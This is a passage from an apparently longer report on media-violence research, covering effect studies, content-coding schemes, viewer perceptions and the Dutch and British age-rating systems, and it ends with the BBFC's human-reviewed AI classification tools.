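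The researchers also may not have measured aggression as it occurs outside the laboratory. Hitting a Bobo doll harms nobody, and college students who give shocks have an experimenter's permission, a reason for doing it and no fear of retaliation. Jeffrey Goldstein similarly argues that most experiments on games measured aggressive play, which involves no intention to harm.

Anderson and colleagues concede part of the first point, agreeing that any exciting activity can make a provoked person more aggressive. They reply that mild aggression in the laboratory correlates with more serious aggression outside it, and that experiments in ordinary settings give similar results. In one, 396 boys aged seven to nine watched a violent or non-violent film before a game of floor hockey. Observers who did not know which film each boy had seen counted the fouls. The boys who attacked other players most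 were aggressive boys who had seen the violent film and then saw the referee carry a walkie-talkie like the one in it. In another experiment, boys in two cottages of a Belgian home for delinquents watched violent films for five nights and assaulted one another more than boys in two other cottages. But boys who live together provoke one another, so this experiment is closer to a comparison of four cottages than of many independent boys.

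Freedman's point about excitement applies less to the best context experiments, because both versions showed the same prizefight, but his point about hints applies fully. An experimenter who tells angry participants that the man on screen deserved his beating may seem to imply that some people deserve to be hurt.

The long-term studies do not settle the dispute either. Huesmann and colleagues interviewed more than 300 Americans in their early twenties whose viewing they had recorded as children. Among the men who had often watched violent programmes, 42 per cent had pushed, grabbed or shoved their spouses, compared with 22 per cent of men who had watched much less. A three-year study by NBC found mostly positive but weak relationships between watching violence and aggression. For elementary-school boys, 12 of its 15 correlations over time were positive, and only two were statistically significant.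 Anderson and colleagues object that NBC's researchers discarded the answers of many of the most aggressive children. Neither study assigned children to programmes at random, so differences between the children's families could explain the results.

### Small effects and preregistered studies

Sceptics have since concentrated on video games, where their statistical evidence is strongest. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 samples of about 21,000 young people followed over time. They preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan in advance so that they could not quietly adjust it to suit the results. The average correlation was $r$ = .059, or a split of 53 to 47.

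In an exploratory analysis, studies that followed more of the recommended practices found an even smaller average effect of .012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Studies whose authors cited no research against their own hypothesis averaged .114, and the others averaged .032. Drummond and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers' expectations influence their results. They also report that most of the ten or twelve preregistered studies of violent games found no effect.

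Drummond and colleagues also say that publication bias inflated confidence in the experiments, because journals tend to print positive results and researchers tend to shelve the rest. They found no sign of this bias in the long-term studies, so it does not explain the .059 figure.

Whether an effect of .059 matters depends partly on values. According to Scientific American, Christopher Ferguson, one of the three authors, had said that the researchers behind an earlier meta-analysis, which found an average effect of .078, "don't find much". He and his colleagues set .10 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and they admit that one reviewer wanted .04 and another .2.

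Anderson and colleagues had answered this kind of argument with an example from baseball. Differences in skill explain only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit in a single at-bat, yet they decide championships because players bat so often. In the same way, a tiny effect could build up over years of viewing and across millions of viewers.

If effects build up within a person, studies with longer follow-ups should find larger effects. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in those studies. This is evidence against the baseball argument, but it isn't decisive, because effects also have more time to fade when aggression is measured long after play. The argument about millions of viewers still holds, but only if the small average effect is real and not a measurement error.

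The two sides sometimes make claims of different strength. Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* contrasts two statements. A 2015 resolution of the American Psychological Association called the link between violent games and aggressive behaviour well established, while a 2017 statement found no such support for a link to serious real-world aggression. Both could be correct, because aggressive behaviour includes insults and shoves.

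*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyses the public data from Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), one of the preregistered studies that found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour. It reports a link after coding the games' violence in more detail and using different statistical controls. The result therefore depends partly on how the content is coded, which is a good argument for careful content analysis. But researchers who choose new measures after the data are public give up the main protection of preregistration.

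*Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026) does the same for a 2024 study by Lacko and colleagues, with mixed results. Young people who played violent games more than others did were also more aggressive. But when the researchers compared each young person with their own average, the relationship was negative. The within-person comparison is better evidence about cause because it removes stable differences such as temperament and family, and it does not support the idea that playing more makes a given child more aggressive.

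Science in Poland reports on experiments in which participants played violent or neutral games. The researchers found no consistent long-term harm to most of the abilities they measured, but players were briefly worse at taking another person's perspective.

These later studies concern players, who carry out the violence themselves, and they compare amounts of violence rather than ways of presenting it. They give reason to doubt strong claims about the effects of media violence in general. A feature such as justification could still change a viewer's immediate reaction even if years of viewing had almost no lasting effect, but the feature would then matter less for preventing violence.

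### Why a feature is not a risk weight

The researchers' predictions are hard to turn into a score that adds a point for each feature that increases risk and subtracts one for each that decreases it. Two invented scenes show why. In the police film described earlier, an off-duty officer shoots a robber and makes a joke, and nobody shows any pain. In the other scene, a villain tortures a likeable prisoner for reasons the story doesn't justify, with a lot of blood and screaming.

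The officer's scene is worse for learning aggression because he is attractive, his violence is justified, he uses a gun and the scene is funny, and all four features are predicted to increase learning. In the torture scene, the blood is predicted to increase learning, but the pain and the lack of justification are predicted to reduce it. The torture scene is worse for fear because it has an attractive victim, unjustified violence and gore, while none of the four features of the officer's scene has a predicted effect on fear. Anyone who gives each scene a single score has to decide whether learning aggression or fear matters more, and no experiment can settle that.

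The sizes of the weights are just as uncertain, partly because most experiments varied only one or two features. The effect of a weapon also depended on whether the participant was angry, which a coder cannot see in a film. And a weight estimated from nursery children with a doll does not obviously apply to adults.

The experiments support recording whether violence is presented as justified and whether it is immediately rewarded or punished, since changing these features changed what some viewers did. The support for recording weapons, pain and humour is weaker, because the tests of those features differed so much from watching a violent scene. Researchers may still want those codes for other purposes, such as describing what a programme shows.

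Harm to real people is a different problem from effects on viewers, because a death threat harms its recipient whether or not any reader becomes more aggressive. Humour raises the predicted risk on television, but in a message between friends it may show that the message is not a threat. In a stalker's message, a joke may be more frightening. If developers copied the television weights into a harm classifier for messages, the classifier would penalise the friends for joking.

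They also can't look up the right weights for other harms. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review of research on how hateful content affects people and communities, identified 43 outcomes, 19 of which had only one study each.

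## Viewer studies and wider definitions: what the schemes miss

In the experiments, researchers decided that a film was violent and then measured what people did after watching it. Ordinary viewers sometimes disagree with such judgments, citing parts of a scene that coding schemes have no category for. Some content analysts have also used a wider definition of harm and found it where Gerbner's coders would have recorded nothing.

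### Which programmes viewers call violent

In March 1970, Bradley Greenberg and Thomas Gordon telephoned 303 people in Detroit and asked each to rate the violence in about half of 65 evening programmes on a five-point scale, from none to "a lot". They also mailed the list to television critics, 43 of whom returned usable answers. The two groups' rankings correlated at .86, and both rated the same 20 programmes the most violent, though the critics gave 19 of those 20 a higher rating than the public did. The results appear in Comstock and Rubinstein's *Television and Social Behavior, Reports and Papers, Volume I* (1972).

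Half of the Detroit viewers first heard violence defined as "how much fighting, shooting, yelling, or killing" a show usually contains. They rated 42 of the 65 programmes as more violent than the other viewers did, but the programmes' order barely changed. The rankings with and without the definition correlated at .90 in one half of the list and .91 in the other.

This is weaker support for coding schemes than it looks. The critics were not trained coders, and the list covered only evening programmes, so it had no Saturday-morning cartoons. Some comparisons were also easy, since most people would judge *Gunsmoke*, a western, more violent than *Petticoat Junction*, a rural comedy.

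For each of several programmes, the BBC sent questionnaires to between 600 and 900 homes on the night it was broadcast. According to a summary in the Doctor Who Cuttings Archive, the number of violent incidents in a programme was not closely related to the share of viewers who thought it violent. If anything, viewers were more likely to think the programmes with the most incidents deserved a "U" certificate, the British rating for all ages. It made little difference whether they found the violence justified or the programme believable. The BBC thought that realism almost certainly mattered, but that viewers' other reasons were probably personal.

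### The same clips, different viewers

Bassett and Shuker (1994), in *Attitudes and Perceptions of Television Violence*, made a more direct comparison. Trained coders at Massey University in New Zealand, mostly media students, had already scored violent incidents from a week of television for seriousness, from 1 to 5. Bassett and Shuker showed 13 of these incidents, each about 30 seconds long, to 85 other people. These are the average scores for seven of the clips:

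| Clip | Coders | Viewers under 40 | Viewers over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woody Woodpecker*: a man threatens to punch the bird | 1 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| *Dennis the Menace* (cartoon) | 1 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| *The Road Runner Show* | 3 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| *Defenders of the Earth*: cartoon robots attack the planet | 3 | 1.97 | 3.43 |
| *MacGyver*: a woman shoots another woman in a car park | 3 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
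| Gulf War news: bodies at a bombed shelter | 5 | 3.30 | 4.11 |
| *Mania*: a girl stabs a man | 5 | 3.86 | 4.87 |

The two age groups largely agreed about which clips were worse. Across all 13 clips, their averages correlate at about .92, and the coders' scores correlate at about .90 with the younger group's and .87 with the older group's. But the older viewers scored every clip higher, by 0.8 points on average. If a broadcaster cut every clip that scored above 3, it would cut five clips using the younger group's averages and eight using the older group's. So coders can rank clips much as an audience would and still be a poor guide to which clips that audience would find unacceptable.

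In Detroit, unlike in New Zealand, younger viewers gave the higher ratings. Viewers under 40 gave the most violent programmes an average of 3.32, compared with 2.73 among viewers in their fifties. The different questions may explain this, since Greenberg and Gordon asked how much violence a series usually contained, while the New Zealanders judged how serious a clip was just after watching it. The older New Zealanders also came mainly from church, educational and women's groups, and most were women. In Detroit, women rated the most violent programmes higher than men did (3.19 against 2.92), so some of the apparent effect of age in New Zealand may be due to sex.

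Before they started, many of the New Zealanders asked whether they should judge the clips by the likely consequences for other people or from their own point of view, and the researchers told them to use their own. The choice probably matters. King and colleagues gave questionnaires to only 23 of their coders in 2003, but about 60 per cent were concerned about the effect of violent television on themselves, 70 per cent about its effect on their families and 90 per cent about its effect on society. An annotator deciding whether a clip is "harmful" faces the same question about whom to consider.

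### How British viewers defined violence

In 1984, the British psychologists Barrie Gunter and Adrian Furnham had a panel of viewers rate violent scenes. As King and colleagues describe the results, viewers took factual violence more seriously than fictional violence. How violent a weapon seemed depended on the genre, with knives rated the most violent in British crime dramas and guns the most violent in westerns. Responses also varied between viewers. People who described themselves as verbally aggressive found violence in British crime dramas more disturbing than people who described themselves as physically aggressive did.

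David Morrison's team at the University of Leeds went further and let viewers define violence for themselves. For *Defining Violence* (Morrison, 1999), the team asked twelve groups of eight people to edit examples of screen violence. The participants included policemen, Second World War veterans, women afraid of crime and parents of young children, and many had a special reason to have thought about the subject. Editing reveals more than rating because people have to show which shot they object to.

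The team identified three kinds of fictional violence from the groups' comments. Playful violence is obviously staged and belongs to an exaggerated world. Depicted violence uses close-ups and graphic detail to show an act as it might really happen. Authentic violence, such as a husband hitting his wife in their kitchen, takes place in a world the viewer recognises as everyday life.

According to King and colleagues, the Leeds viewers called an act violent if the same act in real life would break widely accepted moral rules, and then judged how serious it was by its realism. Some thought it fair to beat up an informer, since informing was never acceptable. By the viewers' definition, the beating might not count as violence. A coder for the National Television Violence Study would record the beating and enter "justified" separately. This is better for research, because researchers who exclude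 "fair" violence at the start can't later measure how often television presents violence as fair.

The Leeds result also seems to conflict with the BBC's, in which justification made little difference. One explanation is that the BBC asked about whole programmes, which can contain both fair and unfair violence, while the Leeds groups discussed particular scenes. Another is that people in a discussion offer moral reasons that have little influence on the ratings they give at home. The Leeds team chose people for their experience instead of sampling at random, so we can't tell from its groups how common these views are.

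The viewers and the American coders differ most on realism. The National Television Violence Study's realism code depends on whether the events happened or could happen. A drama about a battered wife and an action film such as *The Expendables* are both fiction under this code, although the Leeds viewers would probably have called the first authentic and the second playful. But the viewers' sense of realism is also flawed, because most of them had never encountered violence and judged how real it looked partly by comparing it with other films.

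*Audience Attitudes to Violence and Sexual Content on Television* (2023), a study for the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom, suggests that realism still has mixed effects on how viewers judge violence. Participants thought violence shown after nine in the evening had become more graphic, intense and realistic. They also thought it more honest than the staged fights of the past, because programmes were more likely to show the damage.

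### Why cartoons top the counts

Cartoons rank as the most violent kind of programme in every New Zealand survey and in the international ones that King and colleagues reviewed. Massey's coders attributed 36 per cent of all violent acts and images in the week of television they studied to cartoons, and 17 per cent each to films and news. In the early Cultural Indicators samples, which Comstock and Rubinstein also include, only four of 95 cartoons contained no violence. By 1969, Saturday-morning cartoons had a violent episode at least every two minutes, nearly six times the rate of adult drama.

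These totals follow from the coding rules. Coders count a blow whatever its tone, and many cartoons use blows as jokes, so a funnier cartoon may well score higher. The stories were also getting shorter, so more of them fit into an hour. The Massey coders who counted this violence also rated it "almost totally unrealistic/fantasy" and gave it low scores for seriousness.

King and colleagues suggest that a drawing, even a graphic one, always reminds viewers that someone made it up, while film gives the impression that the event really happened. Some viewers discount cartoon violence less than others. The older New Zealand viewers, for example, rated the robot attack in *Defenders of the Earth* as more serious than a dangerous rugby tackle. People also discount some live-action violence. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Viewing Violence* (2008) lists clips from both the animated comedy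 *Family Guy* and the live-action film *Sin City* under "stylised violence".

The broadcasters had used this kind of discounting as a reason to leave comic violence out of the count. Many researchers reply that the discounting may itself be an effect of watching. On this view, set out by King and colleagues, humour makes viewers used to the violence more than it softens it. The media researcher W. James Potter and his colleague Ron Warren argued similarly in 1998 that jokes may trivialise aggression and suggest that it is acceptable (cited in van der Wal, Piotrowski and colleagues, *More than Just a Laughing Matter*, 2020).

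The Detroit survey offers some support for the reply. People who did not watch a programme rated it as more violent than its viewers did for 43 of the 65 programmes, and Greenberg and Gordon wondered whether regular viewers had been "inoculated". But people who dislike violence may avoid programmes they think contain it. And among the 20 most violent programmes, where years of watching should have had the greatest effect, non-viewers gave the higher rating to ten and viewers to the other ten.

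The reply is also hard to disprove as it stands, because both objecting to a cartoon and laughing at it count as evidence of harm. Greenberg and Gordon proposed testing it by showing people programmes with a constant level of violence and seeing whether their ratings gradually fell.

Amy Nathanson and Joanne Cantor (2000) showed that children's discounting can change. In their experiment, which King and colleagues summarise, children watched a five-minute *Woody Woodpecker* cartoon in which the bird keeps attacking a man who accidentally interrupted his nap. The researchers told some children to think about the man's feelings. These children saw the violence as less justified than the other children did, and boys who followed the instructions did not show the increase in aggressive tendencies that other boys did.

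King and colleagues point out that very young children may find even a comic cartoon upsetting, so adult ratings can't show how cartoons affect them. The New Zealand coders said their training had made them notice more violence, especially in cartoons, so training may account for some of the gap between coders and viewers.

### Harm without physical force

Most of the schemes described so far require physical force or a credible threat of it. The Finnish researchers Anu Mustonen and Lea Pulkkinen dropped that requirement in 1993. According to King and colleagues, the pair counted any action, intentional or accidental, that causes or attempts to cause physical or psychological harm to a person, animal or object. Coders also rated how brutal each act seemed on a five-point scale that took account of its context, its justification and how the programme dramatised it.

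The table applies three definitions to some invented scenes:

| Scene | Gerbner | National Television Violence Study | Mustonen and Pulkkinen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager screams insults at a clerk | No | No | Yes |
| Pupils spread a false rumour about a classmate | No | No | Yes |
| A man smashes his wife's phone, without threatening her | No | No | Yes |
| A husband takes his wife's wages and decides whom she may see | No | No | Perhaps, act by act |
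| A father leaves a small child without food for two days | No | No | Unclear |
| Miners die in a collapse after the owner cuts the safety budget | Yes, as an accident | No | Yes |

The husband's behaviour is an example of coercive control, a pattern in which one person dominates another by controlling money, movement and contact with friends. Each act may look trivial alone, so coders need both a wider definition and a unit long enough to contain the pattern, which may run through a whole series. Neglect is hard to code for a different reason. The harm comes from something the father does not do, so coders have no act to mark. In the mine, Gerbner's coders would record the dead men as victims, but they could not use the scheme to connect the deaths with a decision made in an office.

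It is hard to tell how much harm the narrower definitions leave out. The Finnish team found 3.5 aggressive acts an hour across all programmes and 5.6 in fiction, while Massey found nearly nine violent acts and images an hour in New Zealand. Since the two countries showed different programmes, the gap between these rates is weak evidence about the definitions. A breakdown within one study is more useful. Massey's definition included threats and violent images, such as pictures of the aftermath of an attack. Images made up 18 per cent of its total, and in 24 per cent of cases the "weapon" was a voice. Some of the voice cases would still count as credible threats in the American study.

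Even removing the extra categories can mislead. When the Massey team left out threats and images, the rate of violence rose from about 9 to 10.3 an hour, but only because the team also left out "peaceful" kinds of programme and so divided by fewer hours.

The definition of aggression also affects who appears aggressive. *Portraying Power Dynamics* (2013), a study of American evening television, describes work by Jack Glascock that coded three kinds of aggression. Male characters committed more physical aggression, female characters committed more indirect aggression, such as gossip and secret damage to property, and the sexes did not differ in verbal aggression. A researcher who coded only physical aggression would have concluded that aggression on television is mostly male.

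Viewers sometimes object to things that even the Finnish definition would probably miss. In the New Zealand focus groups, Māori participants disliked a scene in *Six Feet Under*, a drama about undertakers, in which a character drinks tea beside a dead body. They also thought cruel language in children's programmes could upset children, who might feel that a cartoon villain's "I'm going to exterminate you" was meant for them. Pacific Islanders, by contrast, enjoyed watching the Samoan wrestler The Rock and did not see his fights as violence, because he planned the moves.

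One good argument against calling all of this violence is that a total combining rumours and stabbings means very little. Another is that coders would probably agree less often about psychological harm than about punches. But researchers can record each kind separately, as Glascock did, and anyone who wants the narrow count can then ignore the others. If a study leaves out insults, later users can't recover them from its data.

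### Ten kinds of humour

The National Television Violence Study coded humour in each scene as either present or absent. Van der Wal and colleagues divided it into ten types: aggressive, slapstick, self-defeating, sexual, irreverent, coping, parody, wordplay, incongruity and absurdity. They tested the types on 107 series that 10- to 14-year-olds had named as favourites. Their coders watched two episodes of each series, 5,633 scenes in all, and could assign several types to one scene.

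Applied to violent scenes, the types separate cases that the single code treats as identical:

| Invented scene | Single code | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| A burglar slips on a banana skin and knocks himself out | Present | Slapstick |
| A torturer makes fun of his prisoner's screams | Present | Aggressive |
| A soldier who has lost a leg jokes about saving money on shoes | Present | Coping |
| A man with a knife in his back delivers a line from an old horror film | Present | Parody |

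"Aggressive" here means ridicule, not physical attack, so the label could be mistaken for a measure of comic violence. Aggressive humour appeared in 88 per cent of the series and slapstick in 55 per cent. Within funny scenes, the two had a small negative correlation (−.17), so a scene with one was somewhat less likely to contain the other. A researcher who finds "humour" in 40 per cent of violent scenes therefore doesn't know whether it is ridicule or slapstick.

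Coders agreed well on whether a scene contained humour at all (Krippendorff's alpha was .91). Agreement was lower for most of the individual types, including aggressive humour (.77), slapstick (.74) and incongruity (.67), but this is acceptable given the extra detail. The one perfect score, for self-defeating humour, is probably based on few examples.

The researchers had also tried to separate cruel put-downs from gentle teasing, but merged the two because the coders disagreed too often about severity. For anyone interested in harm, this is probably the most important distinction in the scheme.

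Funny scenes contained 2.44 types of humour on average, so coders forced to choose one would have left out much of what they saw. The published figures for single types are probably too low. The paper reports aggressive humour in 8.9 per cent of a series' scenes and slapstick in 5.1 per cent, and the shares for all ten types add up to exactly 55.1 per cent, the share of scenes with any humour. They should add up to much more, because a scene with two types counts towards both shares.

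Even with ten types, the scheme doesn't record who makes a joke, whom it targets or whether the audience is meant to laugh, all of which a study of violence needs. Coders marked humour as present if either a character or the programme's makers meant something to be funny, so the torturer's joke counts even though the filmmakers may want the audience to hate him for it. Like the American code, the scheme also covers the whole scene, so a joke counts even if it has nothing to do with the violence.

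### Identity judged by appearance

Coders usually have to judge a character's sex and ethnicity from what they see on screen. For *Portraying Power Dynamics*, students coded the main characters in 106 programmes from autumn 2012 as part of the continuing Cultural Indicators research. They entered sex as male, female or "cannot code", and race as White, Black, Asian, Native American, other or "cannot code". Krippendorff's alpha was .97 for sex and .91 for race.

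The students could still agree on a wrong answer, for example if only a later episode mentions that a character's mother is Māori. Appearance may be the right thing to record in a study of what television shows its audience, because viewers see the same face that the students do. It is a much worse basis for labelling a photograph of a real person, whose ethnicity or gender may differ from what a stranger would guess.

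The study then merged its racial categories into White, Black and other. Its tests include 305 White and 30 Black characters out of 360, which leaves 25 for everyone else. Merging such small groups is understandable, but the results can't show whether Asian characters were more often victims than Native American ones. Massey had gone further and divided people into "white" and "non-white". Nobody could have used those codes to check the Māori focus group's complaint that television shows Māori men as warriors.

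Small groups also make mistakes harder to notice. *Portraying Power Dynamics* reports that 73 per cent of White men and 75 per cent of Black men killed someone, and concludes that the two groups were equally likely to kill. Only 29 of the 214 men in the sample killed anyone, so the percentages must be the share of killers in each racial group who were men. They don't measure how likely a man of either race was to kill.

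### Programmes and media the schemes left out

All three American projects left out at least some news, and the UCLA researchers also left out talk shows and late-night programmes. The researchers had practical and political reasons, but viewers often react most strongly to the real violence these choices excluded. News accounted for as much of the violence in the Massey study as films did. Pacific Islanders in the New Zealand groups found overseas dramas easy to shrug off, but were disturbed by local news in which the victim or the criminal might be someone they knew about.

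Trailers cause a different problem because they show violence, such as an explosion, without the reason for it. King and colleagues found that on some New Zealand channels, about five minutes of promotions an hour contained almost as much violence as the 45 minutes of programmes around them. Clips reposted online also leave out the reason for the violence, and often don't name the film.

Bassett and Shuker thought younger viewers of the *MacGyver* clip recognised the series and its unrealistic style of violence, while older viewers saw only a woman casually shooting a stranger. The two groups' average scores differed by 1.3 points. An annotator who receives such a clip without its source is in the same position as the older viewers, and cannot record whether the violence was punished or had long-term consequences. Re-editing can also add a false context. The UCLA researchers objected that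 *America's Funniest Home Videos* took real accidents, added comic sound effects and cut to a laughing audience.

Posts by ordinary users often have no story. Gerbner's coders could judge whether a threat was credible because they had seen the robber, the knife and the clerk. Someone who reads "you'll regret this" under a photograph may not know who wrote it or whether the writer could carry out the threat. Parents in Ofcom's study worried far more about what their children might come across on social media and gaming sites than about television, which they thought relatively safe.

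Unlike a television programme, an interactive story can show two coders different events. In a game, one coder may shoot a guard and go to prison, while the other bribes him and escapes. Their coding sheets would differ even though neither made a mistake. Researchers could code a recording of one playthrough, but they would then be describing that player's choices as well as the game. If a user writes a story with a chatbot, coders would also need to record whether the user or the chatbot introduced the violence.

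With synthetic video, how real something looks no longer indicates whether it happened. Suppose someone posts a generated video of a real politician being beaten in the street and presents it as news. The American study's code "actual reality" is wrong because nobody hit him, and "fiction" leaves out the intent to deceive. The UCLA researchers gave real footage more latitude than re-creations, so a convincing fake would have received latitude intended for journalism. Viewers who discount violence they know is invented would have no reason to discount this video if they believed it. Annotators need separate fields for what the video appears to show, how it was made and how the person who posted it presents it.

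## What rating bodies, platforms and AI datasets record about violence

Television researchers could publish percentages and leave the decisions to others. A rating body has to give each film an age rating, and a platform has to leave a video up or take it down. The people who make these decisions often consider context, but how much of it they record varies widely.

### The Dutch questionnaire

Kijkwijzer, the Dutch rating system, most closely resembles the television schemes. Experts on media and young people designed its questionnaire from research on harmful effects, and broadcasters and distributors use it to rate their own productions (Kijkwijzer, 2014). A later Kijkwijzer factsheet lists three effects that violence may have on children: fear, more aggression and indifference to violence. The National Television Violence Study addressed the same three harms.

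The Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM) runs the system. It has revised the form several times since the English version, NICAM (2004), but that version shows how the method works. Coders record whether a production contains hand-to-hand fighting, weapons, war, torture or violence by good characters against criminals. They then judge how the production presents the violence, with the help of examples:

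| Question for the coder | Example of "yes" | Example of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Could people really carry out the act? | Karate fights in *Power Rangers* | Laser fights in *Star Wars* |
| Does the violence seem to be in earnest? | Sword fights in *The Last Samurai* | Sword fights in *Hook* |
| Are the visible injuries serious? | Gushing blood, a severed limb | A small bullet hole, a broken nose |
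| Is all the violence slapstick? | *Home Alone* | *Pulp Fiction* |

The second row combines three questions from the form. Violence can seem earnest because it is hard, the victim is noticeably hurt, or slow motion and close-ups show the impact in detail. In the third row, a bullet hole can count as a minor injury because coders judge the wound they see. The American study's coders would also have recorded what the bullet would do to a real person.

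In the invented robbery described earlier, an off-duty officer shoots a robber, who gets up without a visible wound. A Dutch coder would record a fist fight, a gun and violence against a criminal, and would note that all of it was physically possible and that nobody was noticeably hurt. Those details cover much of what made the shot "high risk" in the American study. The coder would not record whether anyone rewarded or punished the officer, because the 2004 form has such questions only for talk shows. For those, coders note whether the audience approves of violence and whether the presenter immediately condemns it.

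A coder who identifies a production as a slapstick cartoon, such as *Popeye* or *Tom & Jerry*, skips to the end of the 2004 form without answering any questions about violence. Gerbner did count violence in cartoons, and they scored highest on his Violence Index. Version 4.1 of the NICAM form has a stricter shortcut near the start, which lets coders declare a production harmless only if they are absolutely certain that it contains nothing harmful, including bad language.

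A separate part of the form covers fear, and some of its questions have no equivalent in the American study. Coders record whether frightening events happen somewhere familiar to children, such as a house or a school, and whether terrified people are always rescued at once. They also record violence against children and animals. For talk shows, they record whether participants are mocked, which is a harm that involves no physical force.

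Most questions on the Dutch form have only two answers, "never" and "once or more often", so a film with one fist fight gets the same answer as a film with fifty. The answers also apply to the whole production. If a coder records both serious injuries and violence by good characters, the form doesn't show whether the good characters caused those injuries. The American study's codes would show this because they apply to each interaction. The Dutch form is much quicker to fill in, which matters when companies have to rate thousands of productions a year, but nobody could use it to find high-risk portrayals reliably.

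### How the answers become an age

A program, not the coder, calculates an age for each subject from the coder's answers. According to Kijkwijzer, the highest age determines the rating. A film that scores 9 for violence, 12 for fear and 6 for bad language would get a 12 and the pictogram for fear. If its violence also scored 12, the rating would stay the same, but the label would also show the pictogram for violence. A label can show at most three pictograms.

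Unlike the Dutch system, Gerbner's Index added its components together. A film with moderate violence, fear and swearing would score higher in a sum than a film with only one of them, but the Dutch system gives both the same age rating. The Dutch method avoids having to weigh swearing against violence. However, when a film's rating comes from fear, the age doesn't show how violent the film is.

In a 2020 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a minister said Kijkwijzer had introduced more finely graded age ratings that January. The change took account of new views among scientists and parents about children's emotional development. *Viewing Guide Dutch audiovisual classification system*, from the European information service Better Internet for Kids, lists seven ratings: all ages, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16 and 18.

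NICAM checks samples of the companies' ratings against ratings by its own staff. In 2018, it found that 93 per cent of cinema ratings, 86 per cent of television ratings and 89 per cent of video-on-demand ratings were correct, with the last figure up from 67 per cent in 2015. Coders also take a yearly test in which they classify a film or an episode of a series. In 2018, 77 per cent of them classified it correctly, up from 63 per cent in 2016.

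These checks measure agreement with an official answer, whereas the television researchers measured agreement between coders. The checks also don't correct for agreement by chance. Comparing only the final age ratings would make coders look more consistent than they are. If a film gets a 12 for fear, two coders can disagree about every question on violence and still produce the same rating, as long as neither rates the violence above 12.

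### How the BBFC judges a scene

The BBFC works more like the UCLA group. Its guide to violence lists factors to consider, including how detailed and frequent the violence is, whether it is comic or realistic, and how easily someone could copy it. The guide gives these factors no fixed weights, but it does set limits for each age rating. At "U", the rating for all ages, violence should be very mild. At "12A" it can be moderate but should not dwell on detail, and at "15" it can be strong but should not have a sustained focus on pain.

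Several of these limits allow stronger images if they are "justified by context". For the BBFC, a war film or an operating theatre can justify a gory image even if no character has acted morally. In the American study, "justified" referred to moral justification.

The guide explains the board's decisions on four films. In *Wonka*, a corrupt policeman pushes Wonka's head into a fountain and gives a warning that Wonka cannot hear. The joke reduced the scene's impact, but the film got a "PG" because holding someone's head under water is dangerous and the scene was too detailed for a "U". *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* got a "12A" partly because the fights move fast and dust hides the worst of them.

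The other two films show how much a content warning leaves out. Both warnings contain the words "strong bloody violence", but the BBFC rated *The Suicide Squad* "15" and *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* "18". The first contains beheadings and shows people torn apart, some of them by a shark-like hero, but the BBFC thought its anarchic humour and obvious fantasy reduced the impact. The second also has dark humour, in a scene where members of a murderous cult break into a house and one of the heroes slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face has caved in.

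The BBFC rewrites its guidelines every four or five years after consulting the public. People asked in its research agreed with the "15" for *The Suicide Squad*. For the 2024 edition it spoke to 12,000 people, and BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024) reports that they had become more worried about violence at every age rating. As a result, particularly intense scenes may now need a higher rating, according to Advanced Television's *BBFC launches new Classification Guidelines* (2024). The same film can therefore get a "12A" under one edition and a "15" under the next. Such changes are reasonable for a policy label, but they make old ratings poor training data for a model that has to apply the new rules.

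The BBFC also considers a film's message about violence. According to its guide to sexual violence, a story that handles the subject sensitively and clearly condemns abuse can have value for younger audiences, and may be rated "12A" or "15". A "12A" film may only imply rape. This approach resembles the American code for an anti-violence theme, but the BBFC can give a film a lower age rating because of its theme.

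### When a scream raises the rating

Rating bodies and television researchers disagree about depictions of pain. The BBFC may give a film a higher rating if it dwells on a victim's suffering, and the Dutch coders record a noticeably hurt victim as a sign of more intrusive violence. The American researchers worried instead about violence that appears to hurt nobody.

The booklet of age labels from the Flemish public broadcaster, VRT (2024), gives examples of violence without serious injuries. In one, a programme in the style of *The A-Team*, people shoot constantly but nobody ever seems to get hurt. In another, a hero is wounded and in pain, but there is little visible violence and the ending is happy. An American coder would probably have been more concerned about the first example, because it hides the harm guns do.

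Both approaches are sensible if they concern different harms. Seeing someone scream may frighten a child immediately, while a gunfight in which nobody seems to feel pain may teach the child that guns are harmless. Parents tell rating bodies when a child has been frightened, but it is hard to complain about an effect that takes years to appear. The experiments on pain do not settle which harm should take priority.

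A single age rating hides this conflict. A distributor who wants a lower rating can cut a victim's scream and keep the gunshot, which makes the film less upsetting but widens the gap between the harm shown and the harm likely in real life. A model trained on age ratings alone would probably learn to treat shootings as fairly safe when no one appears to be in pain. The developer could correct this only if the dataset recorded pain separately.

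### AI in the rating office

The BBFC has begun using AI for the descriptive part of its work. Before HBO Max launched in the United Kingdom in March 2026, an AI tool scanned the service's whole catalogue for violence, nudity, strong language and other issues. BBFC staff then reviewed the results and decided every rating and content warning. They finished in six months. The board estimates that without the tool, the work would have taken its compliance officers about 1,570 working days. Its announcement does not include an error rate for the tool.

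Mira, another of the board's tools, records the strength, severity and timing of each issue without applying any one country's rules. In October 2025, the BBFC began a year-long project to turn the prototype into a product, with a government grant of £988,856. CLEARD, which the BBFC (2025) introduced as a pilot, uses the data from one expert's viewing of a film to produce ratings for several countries. An earlier project with Amazon Web Services also separated recording issues from rating them. One BBFC tool tagged issues in the content, and the other learned how such issues relate to age ratings.

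This division closely resembles the one between descriptive and policy labels. It saves a lot of work because the facts about a film are the same in every country. But the ratings can only reflect what somebody recorded at the first viewing. If one country is lenient towards slapstick and another is not, rating a pie fight in both requires somebody to record that it is funny, as well as its strength, severity and timing.

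The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) checks some ratings that other companies produce. Amazon's Prime Video has rated its own titles since July 2025, after a year-long pilot, and the BBFC audits Prime Video's decisions and trains the staff who make them.

### Exceptions on platforms

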